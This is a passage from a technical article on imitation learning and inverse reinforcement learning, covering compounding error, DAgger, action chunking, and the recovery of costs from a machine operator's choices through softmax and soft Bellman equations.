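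This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Rawat and Rust describe a computational version, in which a grid with N points for each of d variables has N^d states. The statistical version also affects reward estimates computed from the estimated rule, because noise in the rule makes them less precise.

### Structure that neural networks can exploit

*Deep Quantile Regression* (2021) notes that neural networks also cannot avoid the curse of dimensionality without some condition on the function they are estimating. They do better when a function of many variables is built from simpler parts.

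For example, suppose an operator looks at ten gauges, and the log odds of replacement are the sum of ten unknown curves, one per gauge. Because each curve has only one variable, an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 records, rather than the trillion needed for an arbitrary function of ten variables. These figures ignore constants, which grow with the number of gauges. Stone had already obtained this faster rate for additive functions in 1985. However, *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) points out that traditional methods of this type require the analyst to impose the structure before fitting, while networks can adapt to a structure that nobody has specified.

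*Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) proves the main theorem on this. The theorem covers any function computed in several steps, where each component of a step depends on only a few of the previous step's outputs. A network's error rate then depends on the hardest step, not the total number of inputs. A series of fixed functions can miss this advantage. If the rule is an unknown Lipschitz curve applied to the sum of ten inputs, a network again needs about 1,000 records, while a series of wavelets (short, localized waves) still needs about a trillion.

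The theorem's conditions may not hold in practice. It applies to networks in which most of the weights are zero, and it assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, which nobody has proved for the usual training methods. It also concerns numerical outcomes with normally distributed noise, not choices among actions. Schmidt-Hieber adds that deep networks beat other methods only on large samples, perhaps because the constants are large.

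The states themselves can also have structure that reduces the data needed. A camera image has thousands of pixels, but the images a robot sees while doing one task may differ in only a few ways, such as the position of its arm. In the cell count above, only the cells that contain data need filling, so the amount of data needed depends on this smaller number of ways the states vary, called the *intrinsic dimension*. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions on sets with low intrinsic dimension* (2026) proves rates for networks that benefit from both compositional structure and low intrinsic dimension.

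### Opening doors with nearest neighbors

Nearest-neighbor methods can compete with trained networks when demonstrations are few. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021) used one to teach a robot to open cabinet doors from 71 demonstrations, which three people filmed in their kitchens with a camera mounted on a hand-held grabber.

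A network already trained on ordinary photographs learned to turn each video frame into a list of numbers, or *features*, without using the recorded actions. It did this by learning to give similar features to altered versions of the same frame. To choose a movement, the robot computed the features of its current view, found the k demonstration frames with the closest features and averaged the movements recorded with them, giving closer frames more weight. Raising k above 20 brought no significant improvement.

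Each method had 30 attempts on the cabinets from the demonstrations:

| Method | Grasped the handle | Opened the door |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 80% | 80% |
| Network trained on the same features | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Nearest neighbors with features from ordinary photographs only | 20% | 0% |
| Network trained from images to actions in one step | 0% | 0% |

The first two methods share their features, so the difference between them, 24 successes against 16, comes from how they turn features into movements. With 30 attempts each, this is good but not overwhelming evidence for nearest neighbors. The evidence that features matter is stronger, since the nearest-neighbor robot never opened a door when its features weren't trained on the demonstration frames. The advantage of nearest neighbors also seems limited to small data sets. On two other tasks, with roughly 750 and 930 demonstrations,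 the network trained in one step predicted actions at least as well as nearest neighbors once it had most of the data.

*Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) also found nearest neighbors to be a strong baseline, this time for a robot hand with few demonstrations. Its image features had 2,048 dimensions, too many to estimate an arbitrary Lipschitz rule from any feasible amount of data. Nearest neighbors probably worked because the frames from one task vary in only a few ways, so their intrinsic dimension is much lower.

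### What makes an expert's rule hard to estimate

Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, studied how hard an expert's rule is to learn by comparing it with an easier prediction problem. An *inverse dynamics model* predicts the action from both the current state and the next one, whereas behavioral cloning uses only the current state. It can add the missing actions to videos of experts, and it often needs fewer labeled examples than cloning does. Morin and colleagues attribute this difference to the complexity and randomness of the expert's rule.

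The experiments on complexity used mazes of 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 squares. The inverse model infers the expert's move from the change in position, so a linear classifier could learn it perfectly. The expert's decision rule has to encode the whole route, and a linear classifier never learned it, even from examples of every state. A five-layer network did, but it needed more examples than the linear inverse model, and the gap grew with the size of the maze. Changing the goal between runs made the rule even harder to learn, because the right move then depends on the goal as well as the position.

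To test the effect of randomness, they used an open grid in which the expert had to get from one corner to the opposite one by moving right or down, so every path was equally short. With few examples, cloning did worse the more randomly the expert chose between the two moves, while a policy based on the inverse model got worse by much less. This fits the fact that the standard error is largest for a 50/50 choice. But an expert who moves more randomly also visits more of the grid, which leaves fewer examples for each square, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

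Evidence from 16 video games supports the same conclusion. In all of them, the expert's action was harder to predict from the current state alone than from the current and next states together. The policy based on the inverse model tended to have a larger advantage in games where this difference was larger.

### States that the expert never visits

These sample sizes are for states that the expert visits. If a state comes up once in 10,000 periods, observing it 100 times takes about a million records. If the expert never enters a state, no number of records from that expert will help estimate the rule there.

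A fitted model still gives an answer there, but the answer comes from the model's form. Suppose an inspector scraps every machine that reaches a wear of 0.5, so the log covers only the lower half of the scale, where the replacement probability rises from 10% to 30%. These are the estimates for a fully worn machine:

| Estimator | Replacement probability at wear 1 |
|---|---|
| Kernel with bandwidth 0.1 | Undefined (0/0) |
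| Nearest neighbors | About 30% |
| Straight line | 50% |
| Straight line in the log odds, through 10% and 30% | 62% |

The two lines differ by at most about two points within the range of the data, but by 12 points at a wear of 1. The 50% is correct only because we assumed that the operator's probability keeps rising evenly. An operator who would replace every machine beyond 0.5 would leave the same log. Györfi sets 0/0 to zero, which keeps the estimator defined but here gives both "keep" and "replace" a probability of zero. The log odds from a ReLU network eventually continue in a straight line away from the data, so its probabilities usually approach 0 or 1 there, and its most extreme predictions can be for cases where it has no evidence.

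The theoretical guarantees have the same limit. The error rates are averages over the recorded states, and a state's nearest neighbors are guaranteed to converge to it only if the expert visits states arbitrarily close to it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which uses an estimated decision rule as a first step toward recovering rewards, also restricts its results to states that the data cover.

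The form of the model can matter a lot in unfamiliar states, as a robot experiment by Pari and colleagues shows. They covered parts of one cabinet and gave each method ten attempts to open its door at each level of covering. With nothing covered, the network trained on the features succeeded nine times and nearest neighbors eight times. With the signs and the handle covered, the network succeeded once and nearest neighbors seven times. One likely reason is that nearest neighbors averages recorded movements, so its output always stays within the range of what the demonstrators did, while a network's output can fall outside it. When they also covered both bins in view, neither method opened the door.

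## Why can an accurate copy of an expert still act badly?

A copy's actions help determine which states it faces next, so a mistake can lead it into a state that the expert never visited. With no data on that state, the copy is more likely to make another mistake, which can take it further from the states the expert visited. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Because of it, a copy can predict the expert almost perfectly on recorded data and still fail at the task.

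For example, suppose a program copies the inspector who scraps every machine at a wear of 0.5. If the program fails to scrap one, that machine's wear rises beyond the range of the log, and the program may continue to keep it. Testing the program on unseen log entries would not reveal the problem, because the log contains only states that the inspector reached.

### A 1% error rate over 100 steps

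Suppose a copy takes the wrong action 1% of the time in the states the expert visits. How badly it performs over a 100-step task depends on what happens after a mistake.

If the copy is back on course at the next step, each mistake costs one step, and the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 step. If the copy can never recover, its first mistake ruins the rest of the run. The probability that it has made no mistake by step t is 0.99^t, so the expected number of lost steps is

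Σ (1 − 0.99^t) ≈ 37

where the sum runs from t = 1 to 100. The table gives the expected number of lost steps for other cases:

| Error rate | Steps in the task | Copy recovers at once | Copy never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 114 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the loss if the copy recovers from each mistake at once, but almost quadruples it if the copy never recovers and mistakes are rare.

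Most tasks fall between these extremes, and the small machine example is close to the one where mistakes matter least. If a copy of the operator wrongly keeps a machine, the next machine is worn instead of new, but the log has plenty of records of both. The mistake's effect on the probability of having a worn machine also shrinks to 40% of its size each period, because the copy replaces 50% of worn machines and 10% of new ones. After four periods, the effect is below 3% of its original size.

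### Asking the expert about the copy's own states

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave a general bound in 2010, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. A simple version of the argument assumes a deterministic expert, a task of H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the copy's error rate in the expert's states. The probability that the copy has made a mistake by step t is at most tε. Before its first mistake, it is in exactly the states that the expert would be in, and afterward it loses at most 1 per step. The total loss is therefore at most

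ε × (1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the number of steps. According to Foster and colleagues, Ross and Bagnell also found a problem with only three states in which the loss really does grow this fast.

The following year, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". DAgger first trains an ordinary copy of the expert and lets that copy act. The expert then says what they would have done in each state the copy reached, and DAgger adds these answers to the data and trains a new copy. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the copy's mistakes lead to.

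The error rate now refers to the copy's own states, so each mistake costs only as much as one wrong action followed by the expert's decisions. The largest possible cost of this kind is

μ = max [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over all states s and actions a, and Q assumes that the expert takes over after the first action. The total loss is then at most about μεH. If μ is 1, this gives the 1 lost step in the example above. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, μ is as large as H and the bound is quadratic again.

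For the cost-minimizing operator in the earlier example, we can calculate μ from the action values. Replacing a new machine costs $1,000 more than keeping it, and keeping a worn machine costs $200 more than replacing it. A single mistake therefore costs at most $1,000, however long the machine runs.

DAgger needs an expert who is available while the copy is learning, which can be expensive or impossible.

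### When a longer task is no harder to copy

The quadratic bound made it look as though cloning from a fixed record was bound to do badly on long tasks. Foster and colleagues show that this is often too pessimistic. They consider a copy trained with log loss on n recorded runs of a deterministic expert, whose rule is one of a finite set Π of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's expected loss of reward is at most

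8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidates and R is the largest total reward possible in a run. The number of steps does not appear. If the task pays 1 for success at the end and 0 for failure, R is 1 however long the task takes. With 1,000 candidate rules and 1,000 recorded runs, the bound is about 0.085 at 95% confidence, for 50 steps or 500. If each step can pay up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows linearly instead of quadratically.

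This does not contradict the earlier calculation, because the same average error rate can result from mistakes spread differently over runs. With an error rate of 1%, the mistakes could be scattered, so that 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one. Or the copy could be wrong at every step in 1% of runs and perfect in the rest, which makes the average loss only 1 step per run, even if the copy can never recover.

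Foster and colleagues therefore work with the probability that the copy and the expert disagree at least once in a run. The expert's runs and the copy's runs are identical up to the first disagreement, so this probability is the same in both, and a copy that rarely disagrees with the expert in the expert's runs will disagree just as rarely in its own. Log loss suits this argument because, summed over the steps of a run, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the copy would choose all the recorded actions.

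The result requires that the number of candidate rules not grow much with the task length H. That is reasonable when the copy uses one rule, or one network, at every step, as in almost all practical work. If the copy has to learn a separate rule for each step, the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, log|Π|, grows in proportion to H. With rewards at every step, the bound is then quadratic in H again, and DAgger can do better.

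When the steps share a rule, no method can improve on the linear bound for all problems, even if it can ask the expert what to do. Asking the expert can still help on particular problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a mistake in that action is easy to correct at the second step. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can learn the correction instead.

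The expert's rule must also be among the candidates. If every candidate makes some mistakes, the number of steps can again multiply the remaining error rate. Log loss avoids this only if the best candidate meets a stricter standard of closeness to the expert than a low error rate.

### Walking, Atari and brackets

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained neural networks as experts and copied them with networks of the same architecture, so the copies could represent the expert's rule exactly. They scaled rewards so that the expert's average total reward was the same for every episode length.

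In one task, where a simulated stick figure walked for 50 to 500 steps, the copy's loss of reward hardly depended on the length of the run. In the Atari game BeamRider, the loss fell slightly as the runs got longer, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples of the same rule.

In the language task, a small version of GPT-2 had to complete strings of three types of brackets by closing them in the right order. Here the loss did increase with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's rule becoming more complex for longer strings. The size of the expert's network weights, a rough measure of complexity, also increased with length. In a driving game with obstacles, both the loss and this measure rose only slightly.

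These results support the claim that length alone need not make copying harder, but they are weaker evidence about the choice of loss. Squared loss did about as well as log loss on the walking and driving tasks. On the walking task, however, log loss on held-out data predicted a copy's reward well, while copies with nearly the same squared loss sometimes earned quite different rewards.

### Experts who act at random

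The machine operator sometimes keeps and sometimes replaces machines in the same condition, so the bound for deterministic experts doesn't apply. For random experts, the main term in Foster and colleagues' bound is proportional to

√(σ² × log(|Π|/δ) / n)

σ² is the expected squared difference between the value of the expert's chosen action and the average value of the expert's actions in that state, summed over the run. Halving the term that contains σ² takes four times as many runs, while halving the deterministic bound takes twice as many.

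When the reward at each step can be as large as 1, σ² can be as large as H², where H is the length of the task. The number of runs needed then grows quadratically with H, and questioning the expert does not help in general. If no single action can change the value by more than a fixed amount, σ² and the number of runs grow only linearly with H. Random choices between equally good actions add nothing to σ². For example, if it is equally safe to pass an obstacle on either side, drivers who sometimes go left and sometimes right are no harder to copy in this respect than drivers who always go left.

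### Why continuous actions are harder

The argument about whole runs requires the copy to match the expert's actions exactly. It can do this when choosing whether to keep or replace a machine, but a copy that chooses a steering angle will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that n noise-free examples can be enough to learn a Lipschitz rule to within about 1/n, while the chance of an exact match remains zero. Every step then adds a small error, and the copy's performance depends on whether these errors shrink or grow.

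They prove that the errors can grow exponentially even in a *stable* system, meaning one in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially over time. The system in their proof is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. A version with concrete numbers shows how a copy can still make it unstable. The state consists of two numbers, x and y, which should both stay near zero. The learner does not know which of two systems it is controlling:

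| | Next x without control | Expert adds to x | Next x under the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.4x + 0.6y | −1.4x − 0.6y | (1.4 + a)x |
| System B | −0.9x + 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y | (−0.9 + a)x |

In the demonstrations from this part of the system, x is always zero. They show that the expert adds −0.6y in both systems, but not how the expert would respond if x were not zero. The copy therefore adds −0.6y + ax, where a is a guess. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which multiplies x at each step by 1.15 in system A and by −1.15 in system B. Any other guess makes x grow faster in one of the systems. At 15% growth per step, an error of 0.001 in x exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

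If the copy did nothing, x would return to zero in both systems. In system A, x returns because it also affects y, which then pushes x back. The −0.6y term that the copy learned from the expert cancels this push. In the full proof, the first small error in x comes from another part of the system, where the expert's rule is hard to learn exactly.

The theorem shows that, for some problems of this kind, a "simple" copy's error in use is at least about 1.05^H times its error on the expert's data, up to a cap. That factor is 131 for 100 steps and more than 17,000 for 200. A copy is simple if its actions vary smoothly with the current state and contain either no randomness or the same amount in every state. If the system may be unstable when left alone and the state has enough dimensions, the factor can be 2^H for any copy, simple or not.

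Simchowitz and colleagues also ran simulations on a system built from the proof. As training went on, a copy trained with squared loss got better at predicting expert actions held out of training but worse at controlling the system. Random actions eventually did better than every learned copy, because the errors they caused did not build up.

These are worst cases, so they don't show that a typical robot task behaves this way. But they apply to every method that learns only from demonstrations, including IRL without further interaction with the environment. Knowing the true reward would not help, because the learner lacks the transition law. With it, the learner could restrict its search to rules that keep the system stable. The theorem doesn't cover IRL methods that practice in the real environment or an accurate simulator, but there the missing information comes from the practice, not from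 the inferred reward.

### Acting for several steps before looking again

Copies that are not "simple" can sometimes avoid exponential growth. Suppose the next x is either 1.5x or −1.5x plus the copy's action, and the copy doesn't know which. If the copy tosses a coin at each step to choose between adding 1.5x and −1.5x, x becomes zero half the time and then stays there. Otherwise, x triples in size. After ten steps, the chance that x is still not zero is 1 in 1,024.

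Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that diffusion policies, whose randomness also depends on the state, may benefit in a similar way even when the expert has only one action per state. That would fit Pan and colleagues' finding that flow matching can beat regression when there are no alternative actions to average. In the simulations, a diffusion policy did better than regression, and better still when it carried out four or eight actions before observing the state again.

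Carrying out several actions in a row is called *action chunking*. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain that in a stable system, the danger comes from the copy's reactions to its own errors. Chunking works because the copy does not react during a chunk, so earlier errors have time to shrink.

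Suppose a copy's reaction at the start of a chunk can triple an error, and errors shrink by 10% per step during the chunk. The error then shrinks overall if 3 × 0.9^ℓ is less than 1, which requires a chunk length ℓ of at least 11. If the reaction could multiply the error by 30, the chunk would need only 33 steps, because the required length grows logarithmically with that factor. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the copy's total squared deviation from the expert is at most a constant times its squared error on the expert's data, regardless of the length of the task. Their proof assumes that the copy would stabilize at least some imagined version of the system.

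They tested the idea on a simulated robot that has to hang up a tool. The expert was deterministic and the copy saw the full state, so the benefit of chunking could not come from handling several possible actions per state or from making up for missing information. They trained copies on 100 successful runs to predict between 4 and 32 actions, and varied how many of these the robot carried out before looking again. Carrying out a few more actions improved the success rate sharply, while predicting more actions without carrying them out made much less difference. Very long chunks did worse. At 20 actions per second, a robot that carries out 32 actions moves for 1.6 seconds without using new observations.

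Chunking helps only if the system is stable when left alone. The tool-hanging robot is stable in this way because the copy chooses positions for the robot's hand and a fast built-in controller steers the hand toward them. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking made the copy much worse there.

### Recording how the expert recovers

For systems that are unstable when left alone, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the system carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the data show how the expert brings it back.

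Adding noise to the expert's actions while collecting data covers the right states because the copy's errors also enter the system through its actions. If the system strongly magnifies a certain kind of error, it also magnifies noise of that kind, so the data contain more examples of the deviations most likely to cause trouble. When half of the runs are noisy and half are normal, the bound on the copy's squared deviation grows only linearly with the length of the task. The bound assumes that the expert can recover from small disturbances and that the system and the decision rules are smooth. The normal runs are needed because noise can keep the system away from the exact path an undisturbed expert would follow.

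On HalfCheetah, with runs of 300 steps, this simple method did about as well as DAgger and DART, which adjusts the noise based on the copy's mistakes over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than either. It needs only one round of data collection. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was disastrous with noise of about 0.4 on actions that range from −1 to 1, because the copy learned the noise as part of the expert's behavior.

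The inspector's log could be extended in the same way. If the workshop sometimes ignored an order to scrap a machine, the log would include the inspector's decisions about machines whose wear is above 0.5. Like DAgger, this requires an expert who is still working, but it does not require running an imperfect copy. Deliberate disturbances also have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues note that adding equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for robots that do delicate work.

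### Adding a reward in driving

Driving has the same problem with rare states, since human drivers seldom come close to a collision. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco to train a policy that maximizes a weighted sum of two terms:

expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the human's actions

The second term is behavioral cloning with log loss. The researchers wrote the reward as a simple formula rather than inferring it from the drivers. It penalizes the car for coming within a meter of another vehicle or of the edge of the road. The cloning term mostly determines what the car does where demonstrations are plentiful, and the reward determines what it does in states without demonstrations.

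They tested the policy in simulation on ten-second scenes and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. A separate model rated how likely each scene was to lead to a collision or near miss. The table shows the results for policies trained on the most difficult 10% of scenes:

| Method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
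|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper reports that failures on the hardest scenes fell by 38% relative to the second method, which practices in the simulator until its states and actions resemble the human's, and by 55% relative to plain cloning. Practice alone therefore prevented some of the failures, and practice with a reward prevented more. Training on the reward alone produced swerving, abrupt acceleration and little progress, so the demonstrations were still needed for normal driving.

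Across all scenes, however, the combined policy failed slightly more often than the second method and covered less distance. Some of its safety may have come from driving more cautiously. Adding a small reward for progress made the car cover more distance without many more failures.

The comparison is also less certain because the other cars in the simulator replay their recorded movements and cannot react. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined policy, 15 were collisions in which another road user ran into the car after it deviated from the recording. The second method had 6 such cases out of 40. Real drivers might have braked, so the test may understate the benefit of the reward.

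Later driving research also combines the two kinds of learning. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026), a traffic simulation paper, cites work from 2024 and 2025 that starts with a generative model of driving and fine-tunes it by reinforcement learning, in one case with a reward model and in another with human feedback.

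## What must be assumed and computed to get from decisions to rewards?

To infer the machine operator's costs from the 10% and 50% in the log, an analyst has to assume what the operator is trying to achieve, what they expect to happen next, how much weight they give the future, and why they sometimes keep and sometimes replace machines in the same condition. Under the standard assumptions, the log odds of two actions equal the difference between their values, and the analyst can calculate the rewards from these differences and the transition law. Most methods for doing this minimize log loss at some point, as behavioral cloning does. But a low log loss doesn't guarantee good reward estimates, because a small error in a rare action's probability can change the inferred values a lot while hardly changing the log loss.

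### Assumptions about the expert

The analyst first assumes that the expert maximizes expected discounted reward, and can't refute this assumption with a single log. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that any decision rule that gives every action a positive probability can be explained by some reward function. If the operator tosses a coin to decide whether to keep or replace each worn machine, the analyst will conclude that the two choices are equally valuable, and the model will fit perfectly.

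The analyst must also assume that the expert's beliefs match the transition law, which economists call rational expectations. The analyst can then estimate those beliefs from the next states in the log. An operator who wrongly believed that suppliers often deliver worn machines would replace fewer machines, and the analyst would overestimate the cost of a replacement. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption and describe a study of professional tennis that did not rely on it. The researchers instead took the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and inferred what the servers believed about where to aim.

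Analysts usually fix the discount factor in advance, because estimating it from choices takes further restrictions on the rewards or other sources of information.

The last assumption concerns the private shock ε(a) for each action a, which dynamic discrete choice uses to represent what only the expert can see. Khwaja and Srivastava (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, list the usual conditions: the shock adds to the reward, so the full payoff is r(s,a) + ε(a); shocks are unrelated from one period to the next; and they affect the next state only through the action. A rattle that continues until the operator replaces the machine would violate the second condition, because an operator who hears it knows that keeping the machine means hearing it again. Researchers can allow for persistent shocks, but this requires much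 more computation.

Most models also assume that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. This is mainly for convenience, because normally distributed shocks don't lead to simple formulas.

### From private shocks to the softmax rule

A Gumbel shock with scale 1 falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Its mean is about 0.58, but subtracting the same constant from every shock changes no choices, so we can treat the mean as zero.

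In state s, the expert picks the action with the highest total, Q(s,a) + ε(a). The probability that action a's total is below x is

F_a(x) = exp(−e^(Q(s,a)) × e^(−x))

and its density at x is e^(Q(s,a)) × e^(−x) × F_a(x). For a to win with a total of x, its own total must be x and all the others must be lower. Multiplying that density by F_b(x) for every other action b gives

e^(Q(s,a)) × e^(−x) × exp(−e^(−x) × Σ e^(Q(s,b)))

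where the sum runs over all the actions. Only the first factor depends on which action wins. The choice probabilities are therefore proportional to e^(Q(s,a)), which is the softmax rule. With a shock scale of σ, it becomes

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

The same calculation gives the value of being in a state. The probability that every total is below x is exp(−e^(−x) × Σ e^(Q(s,b))). This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by the logarithm of the sum, so the average winning total is

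V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

This "soft" value replaces the highest Q in the ordinary definition. It exceeds the highest Q by at most σ times the logarithm of the number of actions, because the expert can take advantage of favorable shocks. The action values then satisfy the *soft Bellman equation*:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, for any β below 1, exactly one bounded Q satisfies this equation. Repeatedly substituting the latest Q into the right-hand side converges to this solution.

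We can apply this to the cost-minimizing operator who pays $1,200 a period to run a worn machine and $1,900 for a replacement:

| Scale of the shocks | Replaces a new machine | Replaces a worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 0% | 100% |
| $100 | Below 0.01% | 87% |
| $1,000 | 23% | 50% |

Some IRL methods use the softmax formula without the soft Bellman equation. According to Rawat and Rust, Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, puts ordinary action values into the formula. This treats the randomness as errors the expert doesn't anticipate. With a scale of $1,000, the same costs would then give replacement rates of 27% and 55%.

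### The same equations from a preference for randomness

In machine learning, the usual starting point is an agent that has no shocks but receives a bonus for acting unpredictably. In each period, the agent receives its reward plus σ times the *entropy* of its choice probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely.

With σ = 1, the agent in state s chooses probabilities q to maximize the average value plus the entropy:

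Σ q(a) Q(s,a) − Σ q(a) log q(a) = log Σ e^(Q(s,b)) − KL(q ‖ softmax)

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only if q equals the softmax probabilities. The agent therefore follows the softmax rule and obtains log Σ e^(Q(s,b)), which is the soft value from the shock model. This leads to the same soft Bellman equation. Kang concludes that no record of states, actions and next states can distinguish the two models.

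In the shock model, the entropy bonus is the average shock of the chosen action. Q(s,a) plus the shock averages V(s) whichever action is chosen, so the chosen action's shock averages V(s) − Q(s,a), or −log π(a|s) when σ is 1. If the operator replaces a new machine 10% of the time, the shock to replacing averages 2.30 when the operator replaces it, and the shock to keeping averages 0.11 when the operator keeps it. The average of these two values, weighted by how often each action is chosen, is the entropy.

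The two accounts differ in what they claim about the expert. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason for people to care about the entropy of their own decision rule. They mention one possible reason, that entropy measures the cost of acquiring information about the options, but that theory covers only a single choice.

### From log odds to costs

Dividing the softmax probabilities of two actions cancels the sum in the denominator. Taking logarithms then gives

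log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)] / σ

Observed choice probabilities therefore determine the differences between action values, in units of the shock scale. For the operator, the log odds of replacing a machine are log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 when it is new and log(0.5/0.5) = 0 when it is worn.

To get from these numbers to costs, suppose that a new machine costs nothing to run, a worn one costs c per period, and a replacement costs k whatever the machine's condition. Replacing leads to a new machine and keeping to a worn one, so

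- for a new machine, −k + 0.9 × [V(new) − V(worn)] = −2.20
- for a worn machine, c − k + 0.9 × [V(new) − V(worn)] = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives c = 2.20. To find k, we use log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing has the same Q in both states, so V(new) − V(worn) = log 0.5 − log 0.1 = 1.61. The replacement cost is k = 2.20 + 0.9 × 1.61 = 3.65.

These costs are in units of σ, and we cannot infer σ from the choices. If we knew from other evidence that a replacement costs the operator $2,000 in total, one unit would be about $549, and running a worn machine would cost about $1,205 a period.

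The result also depends on the discount factor β, because k is 2.20 + 1.61β, while c stays at 2.20. The estimated replacement cost is therefore 2.20 if the analyst assumes that the operator ignores the future (β = 0), and 3.79 if the analyst assumes β = 0.99. All of these models reproduce the 10% and 50% exactly. Models with different assumptions about the cost of running a new machine would too, so the analyst has to fix some of the rewards in advance, for example by assuming the reward of one "anchor" action in each state.

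### Solving the expert's problem for every guess

When there are many states, or the reward function has only a few unknown parameters, the equations can no longer be solved neatly by hand. Rust's method for the bus engines, the *nested fixed point* algorithm, searches for the parameters instead. For each guess, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation and computes the choice probabilities. An outer loop compares these with the recorded actions and adjusts the parameters to reduce the log loss.

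For the machine, suppose the search starts at c = 1 and k = 4. Solving the soft Bellman equation gives replacement rates of 4% for new machines and 10% for worn ones, and the log loss is 0.892. The search ends at c = 2.20 and k = 3.65, where the log loss is 0.562, the same as for the operator's own rule.

The nested fixed point algorithm minimizes the same loss as behavioral cloning, but it considers only rules that are optimal for some value of the parameters, while cloning can choose any rule in its model class. This restriction reduces the data needed if the assumed form of the reward is right. If the form is wrong, the best rule the algorithm can choose may fit worse than the one cloning finds.

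The inner loop is slow to solve. With policy iteration, the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the work by eight. Kenneth Judd and Che-Lin Su (2012) proposed treating the action values as extra unknowns and imposing the Bellman equation as a constraint. They reported large gains in speed, but Rawat and Rust attribute these to a slow inner loop in the version Judd and Su compared against. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that removes the inner loop and reportedly runs up to 1,000 times faster.

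### Estimating the decision rule first

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the problem for every guess. An expert's future behavior affects the value of today's action, and the log already shows how the expert behaves. Their method has two steps:

1. Estimate the decision rule and the transition law from the log, without assuming anything about rewards.
2. Use these estimates to compute what follows each action, and choose the reward parameters that best explain the recorded choices.

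If the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, the second step needs only the expected discounted total of each feature after each action. The features of the machine problem are "ran a worn machine" and "made a replacement". Under the operator's rule, starting with a new machine instead of a worn one saves 0.37 discounted periods of running a worn machine and 0.29 discounted replacements. It also reduces the expected benefit from favorable shocks by 0.27, because the operator's choice is less random when the machine is new. Therefore

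V(new) − V(worn) = 0.37c + 0.29k − 0.27

Substituting this into the two log-odds equations makes them linear in the costs, and they again give 2.20 and 3.65. An analyst with thousands of states would compute the feature totals once and then fit a simple softmax model.

This method also minimizes log loss, but in two stages. The first stage amounts to behavioral cloning, usually with a flexible model. The second minimizes log loss over the reward parameters while holding the estimates of future behavior fixed. Errors in the first stage carry over to the second, so the result is less precise than the nested fixed point estimate.

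Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira showed in 2002 how to reduce this loss of precision. Their method uses the estimated rewards to compute a new decision rule, puts that rule back into the second step, and repeats. This works because the expert's rule is the best one for the true rewards, so a small error in the rule has almost no effect on the computed value of following it, just as moving slightly away from the top of a hill hardly changes your height. Rawat and Rust report that, if the repetitions converge, they give the same estimate as the nested fixed point algorithm with less computation.

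Another version of the two-step method simulates the future instead of solving equations for it. The usual simulation updates only the value of the action at the start of each path. Khwaja and Srivastava use temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that updates the value of every action along the path from the latest estimate of what follows. In tests that included a machine replacement problem, their method was far more accurate with paths up to ten times shorter. With about 5.8 million states, it was 6 to 14 times faster.

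### Matching feature counts

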